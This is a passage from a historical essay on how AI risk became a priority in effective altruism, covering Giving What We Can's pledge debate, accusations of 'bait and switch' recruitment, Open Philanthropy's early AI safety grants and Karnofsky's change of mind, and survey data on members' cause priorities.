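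Members who answered the staff's request for feedback were split about evenly. Several non-members commented that they had stayed out because of the poverty wording and would join if it changed, so leading with poverty put some people off too. One critic thought these recruits would add little because most of them planned to give the same amount anyway. The critic also thought a vaguer pledge might lose newcomers whom the existing pledge would have persuaded to start giving. Another reader replied that a pledge makes people more likely to keep giving.

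A commenter named Gregory made the fullest case against the change. He argued that almost every morally serious person approves of giving generously to the very poor, which was not true of the movement's other causes. Poverty also attracted people who were not fully convinced by the rest of effective altruism, and he hoped they would keep the movement from becoming an "insular, epistemically overconfident and morally arrogant monoculture". He worried that Giving What We Can would end up keeping its poverty work as an "atavistic facade", maintained by insiders who no longer considered it the main purpose. Michelle Hutchinson, who had posted the proposal, replied that members who gave to other causes still cared deeply about extreme poverty, and that the organization would still evaluate only poverty charities.

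Another member said he had joined because Giving What We Can was not "a club for EA types in general". He thought the change would let causes with doubtful foundations benefit from the reputation of malaria charities. Even a MIRI donor who had at first supported the new wording became less sure after reading the objections. He thought that other organizations already served people like him and that Giving What We Can's clear identity might be worth preserving.

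Commenters then discussed the staff's motives. One wrote that much of the management of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran Giving What We Can, considered existential risk, animals or other speculative causes more important than poverty. Another found it odd that these managers were recruiting people who cared about poverty. A third wrote that supporters of existential risk work commonly saw poverty as "a good introduction to EA" from which people would later switch, and another called it "disingenuous not to acknowledge this".

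A reply on behalf of Giving What We Can said that people who believed this usually acknowledged it, and that teachers often start with a familiar example. The organization explained cost-effectiveness by comparing ways of fighting HIV, without implying that HIV was the only disease that mattered. This is a reasonable defence of a talk or an article. It works less well for a pledge that lasts until retirement, because hearing the HIV example doesn't commit anyone to funding HIV programmes.

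Giving What We Can adopted the broader pledge, but its website still concentrated on poverty. In April 2016 it described itself as "fundamentally cause neutral", meaning that it chose whom to help by how much it could help them. Its *Why Poverty* explained that fighting poverty was morally uncontroversial, that the evidence was robust, and that the staff needed to thoroughly understand any charity they recommended. These are good reasons to recommend a poverty charity to a stranger, and someone who privately thought AI more important could accept all of them. Giving What We Can's *Our Mistakes* later listed "mixed messages and unclear communication about the Pledge" from 2014 to 2017.

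### *Doing Good Better* and EA Global

MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, one of the two books the staff had been waiting for, came out in 2015 and became the most popular introduction to effective altruism. It covered AI only briefly, and MacAskill later described it as all about improving the lives of the extreme poor. Singer's book, also published that year, discussed Bostrom's argument and MIRI's work in its last chapter, though he told readers to "never mind" if such conversations led in strange directions.

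Someone who read *Doing Good Better* that summer and then went to EA Global in California would have noticed the difference. The programme in *EA Global Videos* lists a talk by Bostrom and the superintelligence panel, moderated by a researcher from his institute, alongside sessions on philanthropy, entrepreneurship and the media. One of the organizers later denied that a private preference for AI had shaped the schedule. The organizer said they had scheduled nothing else during the panel because they expected everyone to want to see Musk, and that even the overflow room was full. The organizer also acknowledged that they had tried to get Musk to come. Musk was a celebrity who gave money to AI safety, so his presence was bound to draw attention to that cause, whatever the organizers intended.

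After Matthews's article appeared, a supporter of poverty charities who had not attended the event wrote that global poverty was "increasingly marginalised and dismissed as an EA cause". The commenter thought some people in the discussion might be missing this because the movement talked about poverty so much, often just to recruit people for other causes. The commenter called this practice widespread but declined to name the people and organizations involved, so readers could not check the claim.

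### The charge of bait and switch

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, later made the same charge at length. She spent four years reading effective altruists' public writing and based her paper on 4,836 texts. She argues that phrases such as "doing good" referred to two different projects. In her account, newcomers took caring about everyone impartially to mean caring about poor people far away, while the movement's core took it to mean caring about people in the far future. Because both projects were described in the same words, a recruit could move from the first to the second in small steps. The Centre for Effective Altruism used the marketing term "funnel" to describe its outreach, with a large audience at the top and a committed core at the bottom.

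Her most damaging example dates from 2011, when 80,000 Hours was still called High Impact Careers. A high-school student asked on a utilitarian forum why the group always talked about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this focus was exactly right for the group's "public face", and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk) and direct resources there if an excellent opportunity came up. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising group, Raising for Effective Giving, prioritized the long-term future but found it "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

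These quotations show that some people in responsible positions deliberately led with poverty while caring more about something else, but not how many did, because Gleiberman was looking for discussions of how to present the movement. She chose not to interview members because she expected them to be less candid than they were online. She also treats the claim that effective altruism is open to any cause as a source of "plausible deniability". Her theory then fits both leaders who talk openly about AI and those who keep quiet about it, which makes it hard to say what would count against it.

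Defenders reply that effective altruists had always said they would follow the arguments to whichever cause did the most good. In 2012 MacAskill wrote publicly on LessWrong that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and were then often convinced by the case for reducing existential risk. Gleiberman accepts that the AI agenda was "hidden in plain sight" and that its supporters sincerely believed they were doing good. But a donor who had only watched Singer's TED talk was unlikely to read comments on LessWrong, so publishing something where committed members will see it is a weak defence against the complaint that newcomers did not know.

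Any movement that tries to do the most good may be tempted not to advertise its real aims, since it might achieve more that way. Sebo (2024) discusses this as the objection that effective altruism is "esoteric" and suggests that it partly is, because doing the most good means using that aim to choose other, more immediate ones. But people can be honest about both kinds of aim, so pursuing the larger aim indirectly does not require hiding it.

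### Concealment or a change of mind

A leader who talked about poverty in 2012 and AI in 2022 may have hidden a preference or changed their mind. Telling which requires knowing what they told colleagues in 2012 and where they donated their own money. If they were hiding a preference, they would have privately ranked AI first while publicly calling poverty the best cause. If they changed their mind, their earlier private statements and donations should match their public statements. Brennan's complaint about authors who gave only to MIRI concerned the right kind of evidence, but Brennan did not name the authors.

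Karnofsky is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind, since he published both his objections and his retractions. Beckstead is harder to classify. In 2010 and 2011, as a leader of Giving What We Can's first American chapter, he talked to reporters about fighting poverty while he was already writing about existential risk for his doctorate. He may have believed in both causes, and he allowed in his dissertation that an ordinary charity could be the best way to shape the far future.

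The evidence about MacAskill is mixed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating. He also said he had since "really changed" his view of how soon human-level AI might arrive. So he knew the arguments about AI well before he published *Doing Good Better*, but he may not have accepted them. His comment on LessWrong suggests that he at least approved of other people accepting them. Letters or donation records from 2014 would be better evidence than what he remembers now.

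Much of Gleiberman's material fits a middle possibility, in which someone never says that poverty is the best cause but knows that listeners will assume it. That person has not lied and may even have been undecided, but a recruit who later learns about the AI work can reasonably feel misled.

### What happened to newcomers

The movement's 2017 survey found that new members typically put poverty first and branched out after learning about other causes, with AI becoming more appealing over time. The survey could reach only people who had stayed, so it is hard to tell how many were persuaded. Suppose 100 people join, 90 for poverty and 10 for AI. If 60 of the poverty supporters later leave and everyone else stays, AI's share rises from 10 to 25 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

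Some members did change their minds. One who had joined because of GiveWell's top charities took several years to accept the arguments about the long-term future, but "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, quickly agreed that the far future should come first, but was uneasy that the public materials mentioned it so little. He compared the arrangement to "a conspiracy or a church" where people learn very different ideas as they go deeper. A former employee of an effective altruist organization reported in 2017 that colleagues had said, more or less with a wink, that poverty was what drew people in. Gleiberman gives no figures for how many people left because they felt tricked.

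A 2019 guide for local groups recommended starting with poverty or animal welfare because these were easier to discuss, but warned that people who had heard only about such causes might feel it was a "bait and switch" if they then came to an event about AI. The same worry came up again after MacAskill's 2022 book on the long-term future. In a discussion of *My take on What We Owe the Future*, one reader argued that if leaders thought digital minds were essential to the future, they should tell the public so, however off-putting it sounded.

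### 80,000 Hours and AI since 2025

80,000 Hours (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept advising on many others. It would keep its old articles online and still list some jobs in other fields, but would produce very little new material unrelated to AGI. It referred readers with other interests to groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

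One critic, who found the new direction valuable, wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under a different name. The critic thought the existing careers service would be hard to replace, since it had thirteen years of work behind it and a reputation as one of the movement's "most trusted entry points". A staff member replied that the website did not fully reflect how urgent they considered AI, and that staying broad risked "failing to faithfully communicate our views about the world". Binksmith, also of 80,000 Hours, hoped the explicit focus would make those views clearer to readers. Brennan had asked for something similar in 2017.

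Being open about AI did not end the complaints. A newcomer wrote in *80000 Hours pivots to AI* that 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI might be justified but was made with too little transparency or input from others. The newcomer said about 80 per cent of new material would focus on AGI. Another critic thought 80,000 Hours was in effect telling people that the search for the best cause was over. Koehler answered that organizations always have to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

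The argument that AI would sound too strange has weakened now that people use AI at work and read about its dangers in the news. 80,000 Hours thought a narrower focus could lose some of its traditional audience, which might even reduce its influence on AI. But it also thought staying broad would mean missing people it had never reached.

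## How Open Philanthropy came to fund AI safety

GiveWell had argued more strongly than anyone else in effective altruism that donors should look for measured results. Yet Open Philanthropy, a project GiveWell started in 2011, was funding AI safety research by 2015, and in 2016 Karnofsky made AI risk one of its main priorities. His detailed explanation of the reversal shows which of his earlier arguments he gave up.

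### GiveWell Labs

GiveWell had been looking for programmes that were proven, cost-effective and ready to expand, and it chose in advance the fields where it expected to find them. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) introduced a new branch of research without these limits, which could recommend any kind of project in any field. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on it, and donors had already committed at least $1 million.

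The announcement came three weeks after Karnofsky's post against taking expected-value estimates literally. He evidently saw no conflict between distrusting rough estimates and looking for good projects that nobody could measure.

### Conversations with MIRI, 2013–2014

In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question them about their plans. He brought Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the three visitors often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. "But I don't really know what you guys are doing or why," Karnofsky said.

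Yudkowsky answered that civilization did not seem to be making AI friendly on its own, so MIRI had to gather people who could. He had little hope of handing a set of results to some random AI project 30 years later and making it safe, because its builders would need to have designed for safety from the beginning. Steinhardt saw a trade-off between doing technical safety research and persuading builders to care about safety. The more research people did, the later in a project they could apply it. If safety had to come first, less research might be enough, but someone would have to persuade far more builders.

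Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years, using statistical methods that made its inner workings hard to understand. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include such a part in a Friendly AI, because it would only describe the world. He was nervous about parts that chose actions, especially actions that changed the AI's own code. A method that worked in 10,000 simulations might fail the first time someone used it in the real world, where conditions would be different. Steinhardt doubted that a method that fragile would work well enough to be dangerous.

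At the next meeting, in January 2014, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky discussed whether donors should treat extinction differently from lesser global catastrophes (*Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, 2014). Karnofsky drew a graph of living standards that stayed flat for most of history and then shot up. He argued that nobody really knew why the rise had begun, so any disaster that interrupted it might end it for good. Yudkowsky replied that an event with a 90 per cent chance of ending the rise for good was still 90 times worse than one with a 1 per cent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought people were guessing too much for it to matter.

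Yudkowsky then identified a deeper difference. People worried about existential risk expected something not yet happening, such as an AI improving itself, to decide humanity's future, while Karnofsky seemed to expect the future to grow out of present trends. On Karnofsky's view, protecting economic growth and preventing ordinary catastrophes would do much to secure a good future.

Karnofsky later cited this conversation as one reason he stopped associating MIRI's staff with Pascal's mugging. He found that they usually tried to show that a scenario had at least a 1 or 10 per cent chance of happening, not just that it was possible.

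### A first grant for AI safety research

GiveWell Labs began a brief investigation of AI risk that month. By June, as GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) explains, the staff were trying to find out whether people had good reasons for doing so little about AI. The staff guessed that people did not. They paused the investigation when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which they attended in January 2015.

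The Labs, by then renamed the Open Philanthropy Project, ranked biosecurity, meaning protection against dangerous diseases, first among catastrophic risks in a March 2015 update. AI shared second place with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. In a write-up that August, GiveWell still considered it plausible that people would build advanced tools before advanced agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. The staff were extremely unsure about the danger, but favoured preparing for it because it was plausible and the stakes were so high.

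Open Philanthropy's first AI grant went to the research programme that Musk was funding through the Future of Life Institute. Musk had capped the first round of grants at $6 million and required the institute to spread the money evenly over three years. Howie Lempel, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, read the applications with Amodei's help and concluded that the institute would have to reject some promising ones. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the review panel considered among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August 2015.

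This was the first formal competition for academic research on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to feel that entering had been worthwhile. If the institute turned away good researchers, they might not return to the subject. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research might be useless, but considered this risk unavoidable in such a young field.

Open Philanthropy also published its complaints. The institute had given it too rosy an impression of how many first-round proposals were very strong, perhaps because the institute was asking it for money and advice at the same time. The institute had also told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, which may have led some strong teams to withdraw. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks and was then driving much of the progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

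### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's general approach, "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that most of its grants may fail as long as a few succeed greatly. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Karnofsky added that funders often cannot calculate expected value in practice.

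Karnofsky pointed to earlier philanthropists who had taken large risks. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that people remember such successes and forget the failures, but replied that these donors were already on a short list of prominent philanthropists, so he had not picked them from a huge number of unknown ones.

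Karnofsky warned GiveWell's admirers that Open Philanthropy would break several rules they might expect it to follow. It would not demand strong evidence, and it would sometimes side with a minority of experts and take advice from friends. Karnofsky shared a house with people who cared about the same questions, and he thought excluding such people's ideas could dramatically lower the expected value of the work. He said outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and badly informed, and admitted they might be right. To reduce this danger, staff were to study a field deeply, look for the best counterarguments and consider how much harm a project could do. In a talk, Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2017), Karnofsky called hits-based giving "in some ways" the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy.

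A 10 per cent chance of success is very different from the chances in a Pascal's mugging, because a funder can learn from the results. If it makes 50 grants with a 10 per cent chance each, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, so 50 failures would be a good reason to change its strategy. If each grant had a one-in-a-million chance, the funder would learn almost nothing from 50 failures.

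But this check works only if the funder can recognize a success, and nobody can easily tell whether an AI safety grant has prevented a catastrophe. Hurford, who was still sympathetic to GiveWell's approach, wanted someone to measure how often such bets succeeded. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (December 2016), he proposed a study and offered $1,500 for carrying it out.

### The May 2016 case for AI risk

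Karnofsky applied this approach to AI the following month, writing for the partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance that someone would develop it within 20 years at 10 per cent or more with "moderate robustness", and at 1 per cent or more with "high robustness". He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

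He thought it might cause a global catastrophe if terrorists or an authoritarian government misused it, or if a very capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He did not think such an accident was very likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought it might be likely enough to matter when so much was at stake.

Karnofsky's 10 per cent was the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. The chance of a catastrophe is much lower, and the chance that a grant prevents one is lower still. Suppose that transformative AI, if it arrived in that period, had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that all of Open Philanthropy's funding together had a 1 per cent chance of averting it. The whole programme would then have a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's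 mugging, but Karnofsky had supplied only the first of the three numbers.

Karnofsky considered the problem neglected because AI researchers had little incentive to work on it. Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale. His greatest doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early, because he expected AI methods to change too much for current technical research to matter. That argument was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and he had since learned of problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward. Even if the solutions proved useless, funding the research would enlarge the field.

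Open Philanthropy had also asked 35 AI researchers for conversations, 25 of which had taken place, and had made a particular effort to find sceptics. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but most of the researchers had not thought much about the question. The lack of opposition is also less reassuring because a few prominent people it suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk.

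Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber", and that publicity about AI risk might lead to hasty regulation or make researchers hostile to the subject. He still decided to commit more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other cause, though he was not sure he would find many large grants to make.

### MIRI's $500,000

MIRI, the charity Karnofsky had advised donors to avoid in 2012, received a $500,000 grant in August 2016 (the award date given in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Open Philanthropy published a critical assessment along with the grant. It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, most of which concerned logical uncertainty. Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Olah helped assess them, and Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews from seven professors and a graduate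 student. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its theoretical agenda was less promising than other work it might fund. The reviewers found one paper technically impressive, but Open Philanthropy judged that the five results together were about what it would expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. If so, the review was poor evidence against MIRI, but it gave donors no reason to think the research was good.

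Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to try different approaches, and it credited MIRI with explaining early on why an AI's goals might conflict with people's. The grant also compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy still worried, among other things, that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had discouraged other AI researchers from taking up the subject.

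MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy gave far more that year to a new Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports. These were among its early AI grants:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $1,186,000 |
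| March 2016 | Future of Life Institute, general support | $100,000 |
| August 2016 | MIRI, general support | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5.5 million |

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published the day MIRI announced its grant, Karnofsky (2016) described his shift from "a skeptic" to "an advocate" of supporting AI safety work. He explained his reasons at length in an Open Philanthropy memo, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

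The most important reason Holden Karnofsky changed his mind was that he learned he had misread the silence of AI experts. In 2012 he assumed that any important subject would have experts, and that those who ignored MIRI probably knew strong arguments against it. He suspected that these arguments involved his own distinction between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and gradually learned that their colleagues mostly had no such arguments, but were uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious.

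Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave Karnofsky a clearer test. He skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more carefully. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead, the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, Russell agreed there was a real problem, and many of its points seemed new to people in the field. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use anything like his own distinction between tools and agents to defend or attack the book.

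This was good evidence that Karnofsky had been wrong about the experts, though not that AI was dangerous. He deserves credit for saying what he had expected. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the matter more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He was now giving more weight to people whose judgement he had distrusted in 2012.

Progress in AI also made him less confident that people could rely on tool AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so programmers may find it easier to build an agent than a program that explains its options to a person. Deep learning made it very hard to see why a system chose what it did. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He retracted his earlier view only in part, because he still saw some potential in tool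 AI.

Karnofsky's opinion of effective altruists changed too. In 2007 he had first met many of the people who worried about AI, and had found them difficult to work with and too ready to draw strange conclusions from simple logic. By 2016 he considered the community Open Philanthropy's natural "peer group". Its members had noticed AI risk early, and his own staff's research had led them to other causes that effective altruists favoured, such as farm animal welfare. Many of the staff belonged to the community, however, so their agreement with it was weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would have been. Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy, but thought the change in his social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind.

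His broadest change of mind was about feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. He used to think that people without them would seldom do much good, and he had seen AI risk as an especially bad case. Reading history made him less strict about this. Bell Labs had produced valuable inventions with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had reasoned his way to opposing slavery and supporting equal rights for women long before most people agreed.

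These examples are subject to selection bias, because people mostly remember the thinkers who were right. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by looking up famous scientists' views on subjects outside their own. He found some bad mistakes, such as Linus Pauling's advocacy of vitamin C, but fewer than he had expected. Even so, someone who reasoned just as boldly but was always wrong would probably not have become famous enough for him to look up.

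### Whether he withdrew the 2011 argument

Karnofsky did not withdraw his argument about unreliable estimates in either document. He linked to the 2011 posts as examples of what he wrote when he thought effective altruists accepted extraordinary claims too readily. His opinion of effective altruists had since improved, but he did not say the posts were mistaken. In his memo for Open Philanthropy, he still called it "unwise" to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. He also defended people who had little time for research and gave to GiveWell's top charities, and rejected the claim that anyone who cared about future generations had to give elsewhere.

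Someone can apply the 2011 formula and still come to support AI safety work, because better evidence reduces the adjustment. In GiveWell's original example, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. If further investigation cuts the error to 3, the same estimate shrinks only to 1. Karnofsky believed he had learned a lot since 2012 about AI, its researchers and the people who worried about it. His two figures for transformative AI also fit his earlier reasoning, since he was more confident in the lower one.

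But he did not show that the new evidence was good enough. In the May 2016 post he wrote that the stakes of AI were so high that they "more than" made up for a discount such as a 10 per cent chance of relevance within 20 years. In 2011 he had warned that a discount can look very cautious and still be far too small. He could defend the 10 per cent as an estimate he had investigated rather than an arbitrary penalty, but it covered only when transformative AI might arrive. He had no comparable estimate for the size of the danger or the effect of a grant, so he relied on the judgement of people he had come to trust.

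## Why AI risk gained priority, and how far

At the end of 2016, AI risk was a top priority for several leaders of effective altruism, but by most other measures it was still a minority cause. 80,000 Hours ranked it as the most pressing problem, and Karnofsky had given it more senior staff time than anything else Open Philanthropy worked on. But donors gave many times more to poverty charities than to AI risk, and members who answered surveys chose poverty more often than any other cause.

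### Money in 2016

GiveWell counted $110.1 million in donations to its recommended charities in 2015, and $88.6 million in its report for the following year. The three AI grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2016 to the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and Russell's centre came to about $6.1 million, so GiveWell's charities received over fourteen times as much. Even if all of Musk's $10 million is counted in 2016, the poverty charities come out more than five times ahead. (This leaves out OpenAI, which was mainly building AI.)

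AI was also only one of the interests of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In the funder's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016), Karnofsky expected to recommend at least $10 million each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity.

A decision about funding malaria nets and deworming was a better sign of where the money was heading. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy had tentatively concluded that its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it expected to make with its available money, would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. It therefore advised Good Ventures to give those charities no more than $50 million in 2016. GiveWell estimated that more than $100 million of very strong opportunities went unfunded that year.

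Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, was now holding back money from GiveWell's own recommendations. This was not a judgement about AI in particular, since the money could also have gone to farm animals or medical research. Open Philanthropy had not settled how to divide it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* (2017) reported that staff wanted to do more work on weighing different moral outlooks before they gave away much more each year. Funding for poverty continued. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky (2018) reported well over $100 million in grants for 2017, mostly divided among five focus areas that included AI, and about $90 million more for a group of charities that included GiveWell's top picks.

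### Members' priorities in 2014 and 2015

The survey that Alexander had used against Matthews let people select every cause they supported. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues reported that 579 of the 813 effective altruists surveyed supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk. Combining AI with other existential risks and the far future raised the second figure to 441. A reader on the EA Forum objected to calling poverty a "clear leader" and thought that support was spread fairly evenly over the movement's main areas.

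Nobody had a list of all effective altruists, so the organizers publicized the survey wherever they expected to find some. LessWrong and MIRI's mailing list carried it, but GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism did not. Of the respondents who came through LessWrong, 46 per cent supported work on existential risk, compared with 34 per cent of those the organizers contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues contradict themselves about whether this difference was statistically significant. Poverty led in both groups, so the sampling probably exaggerated support for work on AI risk without changing its place behind poverty.

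The organizers also wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the movement's Facebook group, offering a chance to win $250, and 28 replied. Three quarters of these supported work on poverty and 39 per cent supported work on existential risk, almost the same shares as among other respondents from the group. With so few replies, this is only weak evidence that those other respondents were representative of the group.

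In November 2015, the organizers of the next survey asked for a single top priority. Of 2,352 effective altruists, 37 per cent chose poverty. Research into which causes are best came second, with 9.4 per cent, so AI can't have had more than that. The organizers warned again that their respondents were unlikely to be representative. A year and a half after Bostrom's book came out, many members thought AI risk deserved some support, but few put it first.

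### Changes of mind between 2015 and 2017

The volunteers who ran the survey did not manage one in 2016, as they admitted in *The 2017 Effective Altruism Survey* (2017). But 184 people answered in both 2015 and 2017, and Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, compared their answers. These are the numbers who moved a cause into or out of their "top" or "near top" priorities:

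| Cause | Moved it in | Moved it out | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| Poverty | 9 | 17 | −8 |

Poverty was still the most popular cause. First choices also changed in both directions, with 24 people switching to AI and 13 switching from AI to something else.

The same 184 people answered both times, so new recruits cannot explain the change. Hurford and Barnett also found that about half of those who had joined by 2013 put AI at or near the top, while people who had joined later were less likely to. They thought members probably became more favourable to AI as a cause as they learned more about the movement. That is plausible, but the 184 were less than 8 per cent of the 2015 respondents, and few of them can have left the movement.

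### Rival explanations

One explanation is that people changed their minds because the arguments were good. If so, those who had heard them longest should have moved furthest towards prioritizing AI risk, and the survey is consistent with that. The timing fits less well, because although more people were listening by 2015, they were mostly hearing arguments that Bostrom and MIRI had made years before. Members surrounded by colleagues who favoured prioritizing AI risk might also have moved towards it out of deference. Unsound arguments can persuade people too. If Thorstad is right about the errors in the arithmetic, some of those who accepted it did so partly because of a mistake.

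Open Philanthropy's opinion of AI risk jumped early in 2015, and it made AI a priority that March. That would fit the explanation that endorsements from Russell, Hawking and Musk were what mattered, but effective altruism's members were much slower to change their minds. Ten months after the open letter, poverty was still their first choice about four times as often as any other cause.

The period's most famous demonstration of progress in machine learning came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Two months earlier, its makers had written that people had expected computers to need at least another decade to beat a professional. The match came a year after Open Philanthropy made AI a priority and seven months after its first AI grant, so it can't have caused either. It might have influenced the members who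 changed their minds between 2015 and 2017, but there was no survey in 2016, so nobody can separate its effect from that of other events in those two years.

Progress in AI better explains why later converts came to prioritize AI risk. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and policy. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls being "initially skeptical" that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow down, but each year it didn't. He now thinks people who predicted that human-level AI would arrive early have been much more accurate than he was.

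If a few large donors gave AI risk its priority, money should have moved faster than opinion, because a handful of people can redirect it. Giving in the movement was lopsided from the start. In the 2014 survey, the median donation was $450 and the mean was $8,906. One donor reported giving $2 million, while all the effective altruists together reported $5.23 million. Once Moskovitz and Tuna began to fund AI safety, the movement's spending could change a great deal even if no other donor agreed with them.

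The donors behind Good Ventures relied on advice from Karnofsky and his staff, so their fortune explains why the advisers' change of mind had such large effects, but not why they changed it. Grants may then have influenced opinion by creating jobs in AI safety, which drew people further into the movement. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in the 2022 survey, 47 per cent of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to causes concerned with the long-term future, and 13 per cent only to nearer-term ones. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent. The same pattern would appear if people who were already convinced became more involved, so it doesn't show whether the involvement or the conviction came first.

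The Oxford philosophers Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill gave AI risk academic respectability, and MacAskill was the movement's unofficial leader. In Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017), Alexander describes MacAskill urging the conference to "keep EA weird" while showing a slide of Yudkowsky. Alexander had taken him for a dignified man slightly exasperated by the rest of the movement, and was surprised to find him so protective of its strangest members. Donations at Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill founded, suggest that members did not simply defer to these philosophers. In 2014 its members had given less to MIRI than to almost any other charity on its list.

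Matthews thought AI risk had gained priority because people who worked with computers had brought their own cause into effective altruism. If so, support for AI risk should have grown as more of them joined, but the surveys suggest the opposite. The share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 31 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2015. By 2017, newcomers favoured work on poverty more, and work on AI less, than longer-standing members did.

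People inclined towards technology had more influence on the movement's institutions than their numbers would suggest. In one later survey, 62 per cent of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area put AI at or near the top of their priorities, against 44 per cent elsewhere. The area had under 4 per cent of the respondents, far too few to account for the overall result, but Open Philanthropy and MIRI both had their offices there.

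None of these explanations is enough alone. The shift by 2016 seems to have come mostly from a small group of advisers who controlled far more money than everyone else. They changed their minds, apparently in large part because of the response to Bostrom's book. Ordinary members changed theirs later and more gradually. The arguments they heard inside the movement probably contributed, and progress in AI made those arguments easier to believe.

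### Where the histories differ

Historians and critics of the movement disagree about whether its priorities really changed. David Edmonds's *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025) tells the story of Singer's drowning child thought experiment and the movement it helped inspire. Concern about AI naturally looks like a later arrival in a history that starts there. Gleiberman thinks the movement's core had cared about the far future from early on and recruited people by appealing to their concern about poverty. On her account, leaders only had to become more open about a concern they already held.

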